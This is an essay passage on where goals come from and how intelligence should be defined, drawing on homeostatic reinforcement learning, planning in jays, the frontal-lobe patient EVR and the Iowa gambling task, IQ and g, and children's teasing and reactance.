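| 60 | 80 | 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 80 | 100 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 90 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 120 | 0 | 400 | −400 |

The same meal is very rewarding to a hungry animal, worthless to one that is nearly full and unpleasant to one that is full. If the animal at 60 is also thirsty, 40 units below its set point for water, its drive is √(40⁴ + 40⁴), or 2,262.7, before the meal and √(20⁴ + 40⁴), or 1,649.2, after it, so the meal's reward is 613.5 instead of 1,200. Real needs also interfere with each other in this way, as when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

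Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal that seeks as much reward as possible will keep its body as stable as possible, provided that it gives less weight to later rewards. An animal that eats its way straight from 60 to 100 gets a total reward of 1,600. One that first starves down to 40 loses 2,000 and then gains 3,600 by eating its way to 100, so it also ends up with 1,600, although it came closer to death. If a reward loses a tenth of its value by coming one step later, the second animal's total falls to −2,000 + 0.9 × 3,600 = 1,240, which is less than it would get by eating straight away.

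Digestion is slow, so Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals use taste and smell to estimate what food or water will do for them, and that reward depends partly on this estimate. In an experiment they cite, thirsty animals that had learned to peck a key for water got a new key. It delivered water to the mouths of some and, through a tube, straight into the stomachs of others. Only those that could taste the water took to the new key. But a separate test showed that animals stopped seeking water after the same total amount, whichever way it reached the stomach. A sweetener without calories, such as saccharin, would then attract animals because its taste makes them overestimate what it will do for them. Taste is thus one of Campbell's vicarious selectors, standing in for what keeps the animal alive.

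The formula fits incentive learning less well than it appears to. In one version of the model, the animal predicts what an action will bring and works out the reward from its current bodily state. Such an animal would know that food had become more valuable as soon as it got hungry, but Balleine's rats had to eat the food while hungry to learn this. The formula seems to describe how valuable food is to a hungry rat better than it explains how the rat learns that value.

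If the theory is broadly right, food is an instrumental goal, and the final goal is to stay near the set points. A rat's behaviour is organised to keep it near them, but the rat need not represent its blood sugar or choose anything with blood sugar in mind. The planning definition therefore covers the rat's pursuit of pellets but not the goal the pellets serve. Keramati and Gutkin treat the set points as products of evolution and apply the theory to hunger, thirst and warmth. It is much less clear whether a wish to be distinct from others has a set point.

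### Storing breakfast

Animals can also act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, so their bodies had been warming up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this in a simulation that learned by trial and error which response to the signal worked best. The animals anticipated the drop, but they could have done so without imagining the future.

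Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, describes the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis as the claim that nonhuman animals cannot anticipate an event and prepare for it if the preparation serves a need they do not have at the time. The science journalist Susan Milius gives the example of a cat waiting at a mouse hole, which is already hunting rather than planning a later hunt. By contrast, a person who has just eaten a large dinner can still buy bread for the morning.

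In 2007 the psychologist Nicola Clayton and her colleagues at Cambridge tested the hypothesis on western scrub-jays, birds that store food and come back for it later. Amodio, Brea and colleagues describe the procedure in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (2021). On six days each bird spent time in one of two compartments. In one it found food during the first two hours of the morning, and in the other it found none. It had plenty to eat for the rest of the day. On the sixth evening the birds could store food in both compartments for the first time. Until then they had received only powdered food, which they could not store, so they could not have learned by trial and error where storing food would be useful.

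*Time in mind*, a 2026 review, reports that the eight birds stored an average of about 16 items in the compartment without breakfast and about five in the other. In a second experiment, each compartment offered a different breakfast food, and the birds tended to store in each one the food it lacked.

In *The evolution of foresight*, the psychologists Suddendorf and Corballis (2007) set a demanding standard for such evidence. The animal must solve a problem that does not yet exist for it, and the experimenters must rule out chance, inborn tendencies and simpler kinds of learning. In the same year as Clayton's experiment, they judged that there was still no convincing evidence of this ability in animals. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* reports that they objected to a related experiment on jays because the birds had not preferred to store the food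 that would become more desirable later.

An inborn tendency may well explain the breakfast experiment. A bird that spreads its food widely loses less when a thief finds one store, so perhaps scrub-jays tend to put food wherever they have seen little of it, without thinking about the morning. To distinguish this tendency from planning, Amodio and colleagues tested nine Eurasian jays, a different species. The birds visited three compartments in turn while two foods alternated from day to day, so that over nine days one compartment might offer peanuts, then macadamia nuts, then peanuts. A bird that had worked out the pattern would expect macadamia nuts there on its next visit and should store peanuts, whereas a bird that was evening out supplies should store macadamia nuts, since it had found them there only once. In this experiment and a second one, the jays instead spread their food about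 equally over the compartments.

Other results are mixed too. In *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) overcome their current desires*, Cheke and Clayton (2011) report that the birds prepared for two different future desires even when a conflicting desire was stronger at the time. Amodio and colleagues point out that birds in such experiments could store food more than once, so they may have repeated what had worked before. According to *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, Canada jays did not show the breakfast result. According to *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, squirrel monkeys have passed a test of planning against present desires, while rats and rhesus macaques appear to have failed it.

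The scrub-jays give a good reason to doubt the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, but eight birds whose behaviour has another plausible explanation do not refute it. The jays that went without breakfast had been hungry in that compartment before, so they may have learned the value of food there much as Balleine's rats did. People, however, certainly plan for needs they do not feel, and can even pack warm clothes for cold weather they have only read about. Warmth still matters to them because of their bodies, but no present ache or hunger is pushing them. Anyone making the objection therefore has to trace such goals to bodily needs that people remember or imagine, and remembering and imagining are much closer to planning than hunger is.

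### Staying alive as the source of goals

Some biologists and philosophers think the link between bodies and goals is closer than this. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as autopoietic, or self-producing. A cell makes the membrane that holds it together and the enzymes that make the membrane, and if it stops making them, it soon ceases to exist. Varela later helped found the enactive approach to the mind, which builds on this idea.

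The enactive argument about goals starts from the cell's need to keep itself going, which makes some conditions good or bad for the cell itself, whatever anyone else wants. Sugar, for example, is food for a bacterium only because the bacterium needs it. A thermostat, by contrast, keeps a room at 20 degrees because its owner likes it that way, and a cold room does the thermostat no harm. On this view, only a system that must keep itself alive has goals of its own. This leads to a definition of intelligence as skill in dealing with one's surroundings so as to keep oneself going.

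Survival alone is too coarse for this definition, because a system is either alive or not, and one that reacted only at the point of death would react too late. A system also has to detect how close it is to danger and act in time. Keramati and Gutkin's drive measures this closeness, which makes the enactive view more precise.

Defining intelligence as self-maintenance does badly on Carnap's criterion of similarity. The definition counts a bacterium that swims towards sugar as somewhat intelligent, but not the Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied, although the agent forms routes and revises them when walls block its way. It is also hard to apply to people who knowingly act against their survival. A prisoner on hunger strike may organise the protest brilliantly, and it would be odd to say that the protest becomes less intelligent as the prisoner gets weaker. Defenders can extend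 self-maintenance to cover keeping up a social identity or a way of life, but then intelligence no longer depends on staying alive.

### Survival as one hard goal

The computer scientists Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that intelligence does not need a living body. They define it by motivation, prediction, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience, four traits they draw from five earlier definitions. In their view, a program with no body could have all four.

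Every intelligent being we know of is a living organism, but they argue that this does not show that intelligence requires life. They call survival "just a difficult and long-spanning goal" in a complicated and changing world. It requires intelligence because it is difficult, and another sufficiently difficult goal in rich enough surroundings would require it too.

Ma and Narayanan think motivation needs grounding, meaning that symbols must have stable causal ties to things outside the system. In a forecast, for example, "rain" is grounded if the word reliably goes with wet streets. A system that only predicts the next symbol treats no symbol as better than another. To be motivated, it must rank situations, and in their view the ranking has to come from grounding. They imagine a language model that works on the internet and has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It could sell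 small programs or data processing, compare what each earns and do more of what pays best. A person sets its goals and helps with practical obstacles, such as transferring money.

This answer succeeds against the claim that only living things can be intelligent. Keramati and Gutkin's formula doesn't require living tissue. A programmer could choose a set point for a robot's battery level and calculate its reward in the same way, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies such rewards to artificial agents. The Sokoban agent is also fairly good evidence that a system can learn to plan without having to keep itself alive.

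The answer explains much less well where goals come from. Grounding can connect a system's symbols to what they refer to, but it doesn't make one situation better than another. A thermometer reading has a stable causal link to the temperature of a room, but that link doesn't make 20 degrees better than 10. Incentive learning shows that an animal can know an outcome without knowing its current value. Balleine's hungry rats had well-grounded knowledge of what the lever brought, but they learned the food's new value only from its effect on their hungry bodies. Ma and Narayanan's own example of how a machine learns to tell good from bad is a language model trained on human preferences, and its values come from the people who gave the ratings.

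Ma and Narayanan can accept this, because they say that creating new goals is part of human intelligence and not of intelligence as such. In their view, a program that cares about nothing and does only what it is told could be intelligent if it reaches its goals effectively. That may be a sensible way to use the word, but it assumes, as Bostrom's definition does, that premise 4 of the objection is false, and it gives no further argument against that premise.

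The enactive claim about having one's own goals also holds, though it matters less to intelligence than its defenders suppose. A surgeon operates on whichever patients the hospital sends her, and this takes as much intelligence as if she had chosen them herself. But if the hospital sent her a healthy patient by mistake, she would see that the operation was pointless and refuse. To do the same, Ma and Narayanan's program would need some concern beyond its assigned goal, and they leave that concern for a human to supply.

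## Patient EVR, whose test scores were high and whose plans failed

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient, EVR, whose case suggests that feelings do more than supply goals. If they only supplied goals, someone who lost much of their capacity to feel would want fewer things but plan as well as before.

EVR was a successful accountant and company comptroller. When he was 35, doctors found a tumour pressing on both his frontal lobes, the parts of the brain behind the forehead. Surgeons removed the tumour and the brain tissue it had damaged. Loring and Meador (2006), in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*, describe what followed. He went back to work after three months, but soon left to invest in a building partnership with a former colleague who had been sacked, and lost all his savings. Several employers then dismissed him for lateness and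 disorganisation. His wife of many years left him, and a second marriage also ended in divorce.

Damasio, who calls him Elliot in *Descartes' Error*, writes that he needed prompting to get started in the morning. When he had a client's papers to sort, he might stop to read one carefully for the rest of the day, or spend an afternoon considering whether to sort them by date, size or relevance to the case. *Economic and social values in the brain* quotes a passage from the 1985 report according to which choosing a restaurant could take him hours, because he discussed each one's seating plan and menu. Yet he went into business with a disreputable partner despite repeated warnings from friends, and he did not learn from the result.

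### What the tests found

EVR's IQ was in the superior range, which usually starts at 120. The average IQ is 100 by design, and about one person in eleven scores 120 or higher. He was average or better on every part of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which includes vocabulary, arithmetic and block puzzles.

EVR did well on the tests that are most sensitive to frontal damage, which Damasio had expected him to fail. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number, and has to notice when the examiner changes the rule. Many frontal patients keep to the old rule, but EVR completed six categories in 70 sorts, which most of them cannot do. He also gave normal answers on a test that asks for estimates of things hardly anyone knows, such as the number of giraffes in New York City.

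Perhaps EVR no longer knew how people behave or what their actions tend to lead to. Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested this with five tasks and published the results in 1991.

| Task | Example | EVR's result |
|---|---|---|
| List possible actions | Someone has broken a spouse's flower pot and wants to prevent a quarrel | As many relevant ideas as the comparison group |
| Consider consequences | A bank teller hands over too much money | Better than the comparison group |
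| Find means to a social end | Someone moves to a new neighbourhood and ends up with good friends there | Faultless |
| Predict what happens next | Pick the likeliest of three cartoon panels | Normal |
| Reason about a moral dilemma | Whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife | Between the fourth and fifth of five stages |

The third task is close to a direct test of planning, because the person tested is given a starting point and a goal and has to find the steps between them. The General Problem Solver was built to do the same thing. EVR did the task very well, but after one session in which he listed many workable options, he smiled and added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

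Damasio points out that only the moral dilemma required a choice. Also, nobody in the tests reacted to what EVR proposed, whereas in life each choice changes the situation and requires another choice. The results are good evidence that he could work out consequences when asked, but little evidence of whether he could choose.

### Feelings as marks on options

Damasio at first paid little attention to EVR's emotions. Then he noticed that EVR described his ruin like an uninvolved spectator, and that the story seemed to pain EVR less than it pained Damasio. After looking at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, EVR said that subjects that had once stirred strong emotions in him no longer did.

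Damasio reports the same combination of bad decisions and flat emotion in all twelve patients with similar damage whom he had studied. This does not show that one caused the other, since an injury could damage two abilities separately. Accounts of single patients can also conflict. The surgeon Wilder Penfield removed about a third of one man's frontal lobes to treat his epilepsy. Damasio says that the man could not organise his future or hold a job, but Loring and Meador report that after the operation he served in the army, found work without difficulty, managed his money and was popular in his village.

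Damasio explains EVR's case with the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "of the body"). When someone thinks of an option, the brain brings back some of the bodily state that accompanied similar outcomes in the past, such as a tightening of the stomach. This state marks the option as good or bad before the person has finished reasoning about it, so some options drop out early. The person may notice the mark as a gut feeling or be influenced by it without noticing. The body need not change, because the brain can represent the bodily state without producing it.

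Simon's account of emotion as an interrupt does not explain why EVR found it hard to choose a restaurant, because that choice is not urgent. Damasio's hypothesis can explain it, because it gives feelings a role in ordinary choices.

In the rule for expected value, the marks would contribute to V(o), the value of each outcome. Damasio suspected that EVR could not assign different values to different options, which made his "decision-making landscape hopelessly flat". Suppose the woman with the toothache valued every outcome at 5. The bus would have an expected value of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 5, and the bicycle 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. The probabilities for each action add up to 1, so every action has an expected value of 5, however good her model of buses and weather is. Studying the forecast would not help her choose between them, much as studying menus did not help EVR choose where to eat.

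EVR's values cannot have been completely flat, though, because he threw himself into new businesses and took up collecting junk. Flat values would explain his indecision but not his rashness.

### The Iowa gambling task

Standard tests had not detected the problem. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a card game to detect it, now known as the Iowa gambling task. A player is lent $2,000 in play money and turns over cards from any of four decks, trying to make as much profit as possible. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. The game stops after 100 cards, but the player does not know this in advance.

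| Deck | Pay per card | Pay for ten cards | Penalties in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $1,000 | $1,250, in five penalties | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,000 | $1,250, in a single penalty | −$250 |
| C | $50 | $500 | $250, in frequent small penalties | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $500 | $250, in rarer, larger penalties | +$250 |

At these rates, someone who took all 100 cards from A and B would lose $2,500, more than the loan, while someone who kept to C and D would gain $2,500. Players cannot easily calculate this as they go. Bechara and colleagues asked some healthy people with excellent memories and high IQs to keep track aloud, and even they could not give a net figure for each deck.

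The main experiment tested EVR, six patients with similar brain damage, and 44 healthy people. The healthy players tried all four decks, went back to A and B for a while, and then gradually shifted to C and D. EVR and the six similar patients began the same way but kept returning to A and B. Nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain did as well as the healthy group, so brain damage in general does not explain the result. EVR repeated the game three times over the following months without improving, whereas healthy players got better with repetition.

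The difference between the groups was very large, but seven patients is a small sample. The experimenters also chose the six partly because these patients made bad decisions in life, so the experiment does not show how often such damage has this effect.

Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients are insensitive to future consequences, good or bad, and not simply greedy for the $100 cards. In another version of the game, the penalties came at once and the rewards later, and the patients were swayed more by the immediate penalties, which greed does not explain. The team suggested two possible causes. Ideas of future outcomes might fade before the patients can reason about them, or the ideas might last without being marked as good or bad. The team's early measurements favoured the second cause, or a combination of the two.

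### What players know and what they do

In 1997 the same laboratory reported that healthy players start to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat slightly when about to pick from one, before they can say which decks are bad. The patients did not develop this response. If the report was right, these bodily signals guide people before conscious knowledge does.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players had known more than they said. The experimenters had only asked them to tell all they knew about the game and how they felt about it, and people often leave out what they are unsure of. Maia and McClelland asked 20 students more specific questions after the first 20 cards and after every ten cards from then on. The students rated each deck, estimated its average result, and said which deck they would choose if they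 could use only one. Nearly all the students who were choosing well could also say which decks were good, and knew enough about the payoffs to justify their answers. They knew the best strategy more reliably than they followed it. Another 20 students answered the original questions and gave much the same results as in 1997.

Unconscious marks are therefore not needed to explain how healthy people play, though Maia and McClelland say they have not ruled them out. They also cite an experiment in which other researchers changed the decks so that the good ones had the bigger swings. Players then sweated more before picking from the good decks, which suggests that sweating reflects uncertainty rather than badness. In a reply, Bechara (2005) points out that Maia and McClelland tested no patients and did not measure skin responses. A defender of the hypothesis can add that we still need to explain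 why some patients picked from the bad decks even though they could correctly say which ones were bad.

Maia and McClelland's criticism of the claim that the patients are insensitive to the future is more damaging. In this game, every penalty comes with the card that causes it, so a player who cared only about the next card should still avoid A and B, which lose $25 per card on average. Maia and McClelland think the patients fail because A and B look so good at first. Deck B, for example, pays $100 nine times in a row before it takes $1,250, and the patients may find it hard to give up a choice that used to pay. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this idea by reordering the cards so that the bad decks no longer began with a run of wins. Patients with damage like EVR's to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, then played about as well as healthy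 people.

In another experiment that Maia and McClelland describe, patients with damage in the same general region learned to earn points by touching one pattern on a screen and not another. When the experimenters swapped the patterns, the patients could say that the rule had changed but kept responding as before. They resemble the rats that kept pressing a lever for food that had lost its value. On this account, the old value of an action keeps controlling it after the person has learned the new one. The fault is still in how people value options, not in how they predict results, but it doesn't have to involve the body.

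In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) tested patients' values directly by asking people with and without ventromedial damage to choose repeatedly between artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. The patients' choices varied more than other people's but were consistent with transitivity, one of the conditions for describing preferences with a reward. So these patients do have values, but the values seem unsteady, which fits EVR's mixture of dithering and rashness better than a flat landscape does.

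### Intelligence as what tests measure

EVR is also a difficult case for anyone who defines intelligence by test scores. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. By that definition, EVR was more intelligent than about nine people in ten, even after he had lost his job, savings and marriage.

The definition is less empty than it sounds. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. He explained this by a general factor, g, that affects them all. In the simplest version of his theory, each test has a loading, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly its scores depend on g. The correlation between two tests, which is 0 if their scores are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly, is the product of their loadings:

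r₁₂ = λ₁ × λ₂

If a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 and a block puzzle 0.7, their correlation should be 0.56. Psychologists measure the correlations and work back to the loadings. Because an IQ combines the results of many tests, it is a fairly good estimate of g.

However, g describes how people differ from one another. If most people who reason well on paper also make sensible choices, a test of reasoning will predict sensible choices without measuring them. An injury can damage one of these abilities and spare the other, and the prediction will then be wrong for that person.

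Psychologists have never agreed that intelligence means g. For a book published in 1986, Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked about two dozen experts to define intelligence. An American Psychological Association task force chaired by Ulric Neisser later remarked that the experts gave two dozen somewhat different definitions. Many mentioned reasoning and problem solving, some mentioned adapting to one's surroundings, and some mentioned whatever a culture values. EVR did well at reasoning and problem solving but badly at adapting to his surroundings.

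A defender of testing can reply that EVR took the wrong tests. Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, which includes vocabulary and general knowledge, from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A Wechsler IQ depends on both, so a well-educated person's knowledge can keep it high. Duncan, Burgess and Emslie (1995) argue in *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* that whether frontal patients seem to keep their intelligence depends on how we measure general intelligence (g). They found that some patients with high Wechsler IQs do badly on tests of fluid reasoning.

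In 1996 Duncan and other colleagues connected g with a failure that looks more like EVR's trouble at work. Participants read out letters from one side of a screen, and a plus or minus sign indicated which side to watch next. Some ignored the sign even though they could repeat the rule when asked, a failure Duncan called goal neglect. It was common in frontal patients and in healthy people with low g, and rare in people with high g. EVR similarly neglected his sorting when one of the papers interested him. If this happened because his g had fallen, his case supports the use of tests, as long as they measure fluid reasoning.

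It is uncertain whether EVR's fluid intelligence had declined. Roca, Parr and colleagues found, in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, that a loss of fluid intelligence entirely explains why frontal patients do badly at the Wisconsin card test. EVR did well at the test, so he had probably lost little fluid intelligence. But a study of 227 patients with brain tumours or strokes, reported in the trade magazine Lab Manager, found that fluid intelligence suffered mostly after damage to the right frontal lobe, and EVR's damage was worse on the right. Researchers also disagree about whether frontal damage especially impairs fluid intelligence. A comparison of 80 patients with prefrontal damage and 80 with damage elsewhere found no special loss in the first group.

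Duncan and colleagues' result is a problem for Boring's definition even if it doesn't apply to EVR. If two respected tests give conflicting results for the same patient, then "what the tests test" is more than one thing. Deciding which test to trust requires an idea of intelligence that does not come from the tests.

### Whether EVR was still intelligent

EVR's high Wechsler scores are weak evidence that someone can be intelligent without being able to plan, because he could still do much of what planning involves. He could work out a plan when someone set him a problem, but he had trouble choosing from his list of options and keeping to his choice. Damasio describes a similar patient, a New York stockbroker who stayed at home after his operation, making plans for his return to work but never carrying out even the simplest of them. The planning definition counts choosing as part of planning,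 so both men had kept one part of the ability and lost another.

It is at least as natural to say that he had lost part of his intelligence. Damasio writes that EVR was neither stupid nor ignorant but often acted as if he were, and that his family could not understand how someone so knowledgeable could be so foolish. This description does not depend on whether his g had fallen. If intelligence is skill at acting sensibly in one's situation, EVR had become less intelligent, whatever his scores. In everyday language we can say this, but we can also call him a clever man with terrible judgement, so the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" does not determine whether he had lost any.

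Damasio thinks feeling is part of planning as well as a source of goals. The evidence supports about half of this view. To compare outcomes, a planner needs values that are available at the moment of choice, steady enough to settle it and up to date. EVR's hours spent choosing restaurants, other patients' unsteady preferences and their return to decks they knew were bad all look like failures to value outcomes rather than to foresee them. It is much less certain that these values come from bodily states, since the results of the card game can be explained without such states. EVR's feelings and judgement failed together, which makes the idea plausible but doesn't establish it.

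A planner also needs values to know when to stop. Simon said one way a goal can end is that the system finds something good enough, and recognising this requires a judgement of value. Without that judgement, a planner can always read another menu or find another way to sort the papers.

A defender of the planning definition can accept all this, because the rule always included V(o) and does not require anyone to feel it. Stockfish, for example, compares chess positions with numbers. But the defender can then no longer treat the goal as settled before planning starts, as it was for the General Problem Solver once a user had described it. EVR could have described his goals just as clearly. He wanted to keep a job, invest his money well and have dinner, but these goals did not reliably affect which option he took next.

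## A child who says "bow" for "cow" and the wish to be distinct

Whereas EVR had goals he failed to act on, young children often do something on a whim and then find they want to do it again. In The Hinternet's *AGI Is Impossible* (2025), the philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu imagines five-year-old twin brothers riding through the countryside in their mother's car. They decide to call the cows "bows", which rhymes with "cows". Their mother's face changes, perhaps from annoyance or delight, and the boys enjoy this so much that they keep saying it.

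Smith-Ruiu uses the twins to argue against a common definition of artificial general intelligence, an AI system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. He says the boys are mainly engaging in "affect-rich play" with someone close to them, not giving cows a new name, and he suspects that most language serves the same purpose. On his account, people evolved speech largely to share feeling, and record-keeping and contracts are late, specialised uses of it. Most of what people wish to do therefore has no name and would never appear on a list of tasks. He does not mention a wish to be distinct.

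That wish appears in a second essay in The Hinternet, where Smith-Ruiu answers his critics. He admits that he started with a definition about intellectual tasks and then argued about tasks of every kind, but he stands by his argument. "Human beings do not wish to perform intellectual tasks," he writes. They wish to make a name for themselves, find a lover, or prove wrong the stepfather who said they would never amount to anything. He points to a boy who had just won a world competition for adding four-digit numbers and was full of nerves and joy. He thinks a description of only the sums leaves out the real cause of what the boy was doing. He adds that AI researchers now use "intellect" almost as a synonym for "power", meaning the ability to bring about effects, and that this usage suits the technology industry.

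The complaint about power is much like Patel's, and it applies more to the goal-achievement definition than to the planning definition. The argument about motives supports the premise that human goals come from non-rational sources, which most defenders of the planning definition already accept. The boy's excitement explains why he practised but not how he gets the sums right, which a calculator does without excitement. Smith-Ruiu also contrasts wanting to solve a problem with wanting to have an emotional experience, but the rule for expected value applies to both. The look on a mother's face can be an outcome with a value, just like arriving at the dentist on time. By the tenth "bow", the twins can predict that look and are speaking in order to see it. The first "bow" is harder to explain this way, because they learned its effect only by saying it.

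### Teasing before the first words

Smith-Ruiu made up the twins, but real children do much the same thing from a surprisingly early age. *Infant clowns*, by the psychologist Vasudevi Reddy (2001), draws on two studies that followed infants aged 7 to 11 months through interviews with their parents. Teasing is hard to produce on demand, so Reddy has relied mainly on what parents told her or dictated into a recorder, and occasionally on video. *Playing with Expectations* (Airenti, 2016) adds parents' reports about older children. The first three cases below come from Reddy's research and the last from Airenti's article.

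| Age | Record | What the child did |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | Video | Held out a biscuit to her father, pulled it back as he reached for it, smiled, and did it again |
| 11 months | Interview with mother | Already used "Mummy" and "Daddy" correctly, but pointed at her mother, said "Daddy" and insisted on it until a cheeky look gave her away |
| 13 months | Mother's dictation | Opened his mouth in a silent scream after his mother told him not to scream |
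| 2½ years | Parent's report | Answered "Moo" when asked what sound a horse makes, and laughed |

*Just kidding* (Eckert, Winkler and Cartmill, 2020) reviews this research. From about eight months, infants offer things and withdraw them, playfully defy prohibitions, and disrupt what other people are doing. They usually repeat the act several times while smiling and watching the other person, and they rarely repeat one that causes distress. This is good evidence that they are aiming for an amused reaction, because they keep doing what produces one and drop what doesn't. Airenti thinks older children also enjoy their parents' uncertainty about whether a wrong answer is a joke or a mistake. Parents are most likely to be uncertain when the child has just learned the right answer, and children tend to play with new skills.

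Fond parents may mistake an accident for mischief, so experiments are a useful check. In *Just teasing*, Colle, Grosse and colleagues (2023) tested how infants respond to being teased. By 12 months, infants looked and reached differently depending on whether an adult was teasing, trying to do something or refusing. By 18 months, they also smiled more at the teasing. If one-year-olds can recognise teasing, it is more plausible that they can tease others, though the experiment does not show that eight-month-olds can.

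Other apes tease too. Eckert and colleagues cite a chimpanzee that held bread out through wire mesh until a hen came to peck at it, then snatched it away, about fifty times in one meal. They also describe Koko, a gorilla taught to sign, who was asked what her keeper used to clean her teeth and signed "foot" with a playful expression. Eckert's team warns that trainers can easily read too much into such signs. *Spontaneous playful teasing in four great ape species* describes teasing in chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans, so teasing probably does not depend on language, let alone on a wish to make a name for oneself.

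Infant teasing is therefore fairly good evidence that infants have a goal, but poor evidence that they want to be distinct. The research better fits Smith-Ruiu's own interpretation of the twins, which is that they are playing with someone they love.

### Refusing, and wanting what is out of reach

Some of a toddler's refusals are teases too, even though a toddler who says no looks more like someone who wants to be different. In one of Airenti's examples, an aunt asked a girl of two years and three months for a kiss. The girl answered "No, never!", saw that her aunt looked sad, and smothered her with kisses.

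In 1990 the psychologists Susan Crockenberg and Cindy Litman watched two-year-olds with their mothers and distinguished two kinds of serious refusal: self-assertion, such as saying "No, want to play", and defiance, such as doing more of what the mother has asked the child to stop. Self-assertion was more common when mothers combined clear requests with explanation, and defiance was more common when they relied on anger and force. The child who wants to go on playing has an ordinary goal that conflicts with her mother's. Only defiance looks like opposition for its own sake, and even a defiant child may simply be angry.

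Psychologists call a related tendency reactance. *A 50-Year Review of Psychological Reactance Theory: Do Not Read This Article* (Rosenberg and Siegel, 2018) defines it as a motivational state that arises when something threatens or removes a person's freedom to act, and that drives the person to restore that freedom.

Sharon Brehm and Marcia Weinraub looked for reactance in two-year-olds in a 1977 experiment that Robert Cialdini describes in *Influence*. Boys came into a room with two equally attractive toys, one beside a transparent barrier and the other behind it. When the barrier was about a foot high, the boys could reach over it, and they touched both toys equally soon. When it was two feet high and they had to go round it, they reached the toy behind it about three times as fast as the one beside it. Girls did not react this way, though Cialdini cites later work suggesting that they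 respond more to limits that people impose than to physical barriers.

The toy was the same behind either barrier, so its value to the boys seems to have depended on how hard it was to get. This is odd if V(o) covers only the toy. It makes more sense if a boy also wants to be free to take either toy, because walking round the barrier gives him both the toy and the freedom. A defender of the planning definition can then treat freedom as one of the boy's goals.

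Reactance seems to continue past toddlerhood. *心理的リアクタンスにおける性差と年齢差* (1994), a Japanese study of sex and age differences in reactance, measured how 800 schoolchildren in five grades, from the second to the tenth, resisted when their mothers' words threatened their freedom. Emotional, verbal and behavioural resistance all increased with grade. All three were stronger when the mother's demand went against the child's own attitude, so at least part of the resistance was ordinary disagreement about what to do.

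Wanting freedom is different from wanting to be distinct. A child alone in a room can want to get round a barrier without comparing herself with anybody. *Understanding Psychological Reactance* (Steindl, Jonas and colleagues, 2015) also discusses vicarious reactance, which people feel when someone else's freedom is threatened. A person who is indignant on a stranger's behalf is not trying to stand out from the stranger.

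### Why people want to differ

The philosopher G. W. F. Hegel gave an influential account of this wish in *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). A person who eats an apple shows that she is independent of it, but then the apple is gone and she needs another to show it again. Another person can acknowledge her and still be there afterwards. Hegel therefore thought that people become fully conscious of themselves only through recognition by others. In his story, two people each demand this recognition without wanting to give it, so they fight. One gives in for fear of death and becomes the other's servant. The victory disappoints the master because he does not respect the person who now recognizes him. The servant comes to see himself in the things he makes.

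The literary critic René Girard thought that people copy their desires from others. In *Deceit, Desire, and the Novel* (1961), his examples include Don Quixote, who wants to be a knight because Amadis of Gaul, the hero of a romance, was one. Amadis is fictional, so he cannot compete with Don Quixote. But if the person we copy lives next door, we both want the same job or the same lover, and we become rivals. Each rival then insists that the desire was originally his own. On Girard's view, the wish to be distinct is largely a refusal to admit that we are copying. In 2012 Maël Lebreton and colleagues reported that people find objects more desirable after seeing that someone else is after them. This supports Girard's claim that people copy desires, but it doesn't show that copying explains why they want to differ.

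In 1991 the psychologist Marilynn Brewer proposed that people have two opposing needs, to belong and to be distinct, and that meeting one strengthens the other. People should therefore prefer groups large enough to give them a sense of belonging and small enough to set them apart. A teenager who dresses exactly like her four best friends and nothing like her parents satisfies both needs. If Brewer is right, distinctness has something like a set point, as body temperature does in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, although there is no comparable unit for measuring it.

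Brewer, Jorge Manzi and John Shaw tested the theory in 1993 by telling students that their guesses about the number of dots on a screen put them in a large group or a small one. Some students also received instructions that made them feel anonymous. As the theory predicts, the anonymous students valued belonging to the small group more than the large one. The groups meant nothing outside the laboratory, so the students probably had no practical reason for their preference. But the result concerns being distinct as a member of a group, while Smith-Ruiu's examples, such as having a theorem named after oneself, concern standing out alone.

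### Distinctness as one more goal

If the wish to be distinct is a goal like any other, it should pass the test proposed for the school leaver. People who cannot be distinct in one way should try another, and those who are already distinct should stop trying.

Roland Imhoff and Hans-Peter Erb ran a test of this kind in 2009. They gave some people personality feedback that made them seem very average, and these people then agreed with a majority opinion less than they otherwise would have. The effect disappeared when people first had another opportunity to feel unique. We would expect this if disagreeing was only a means of being distinct.

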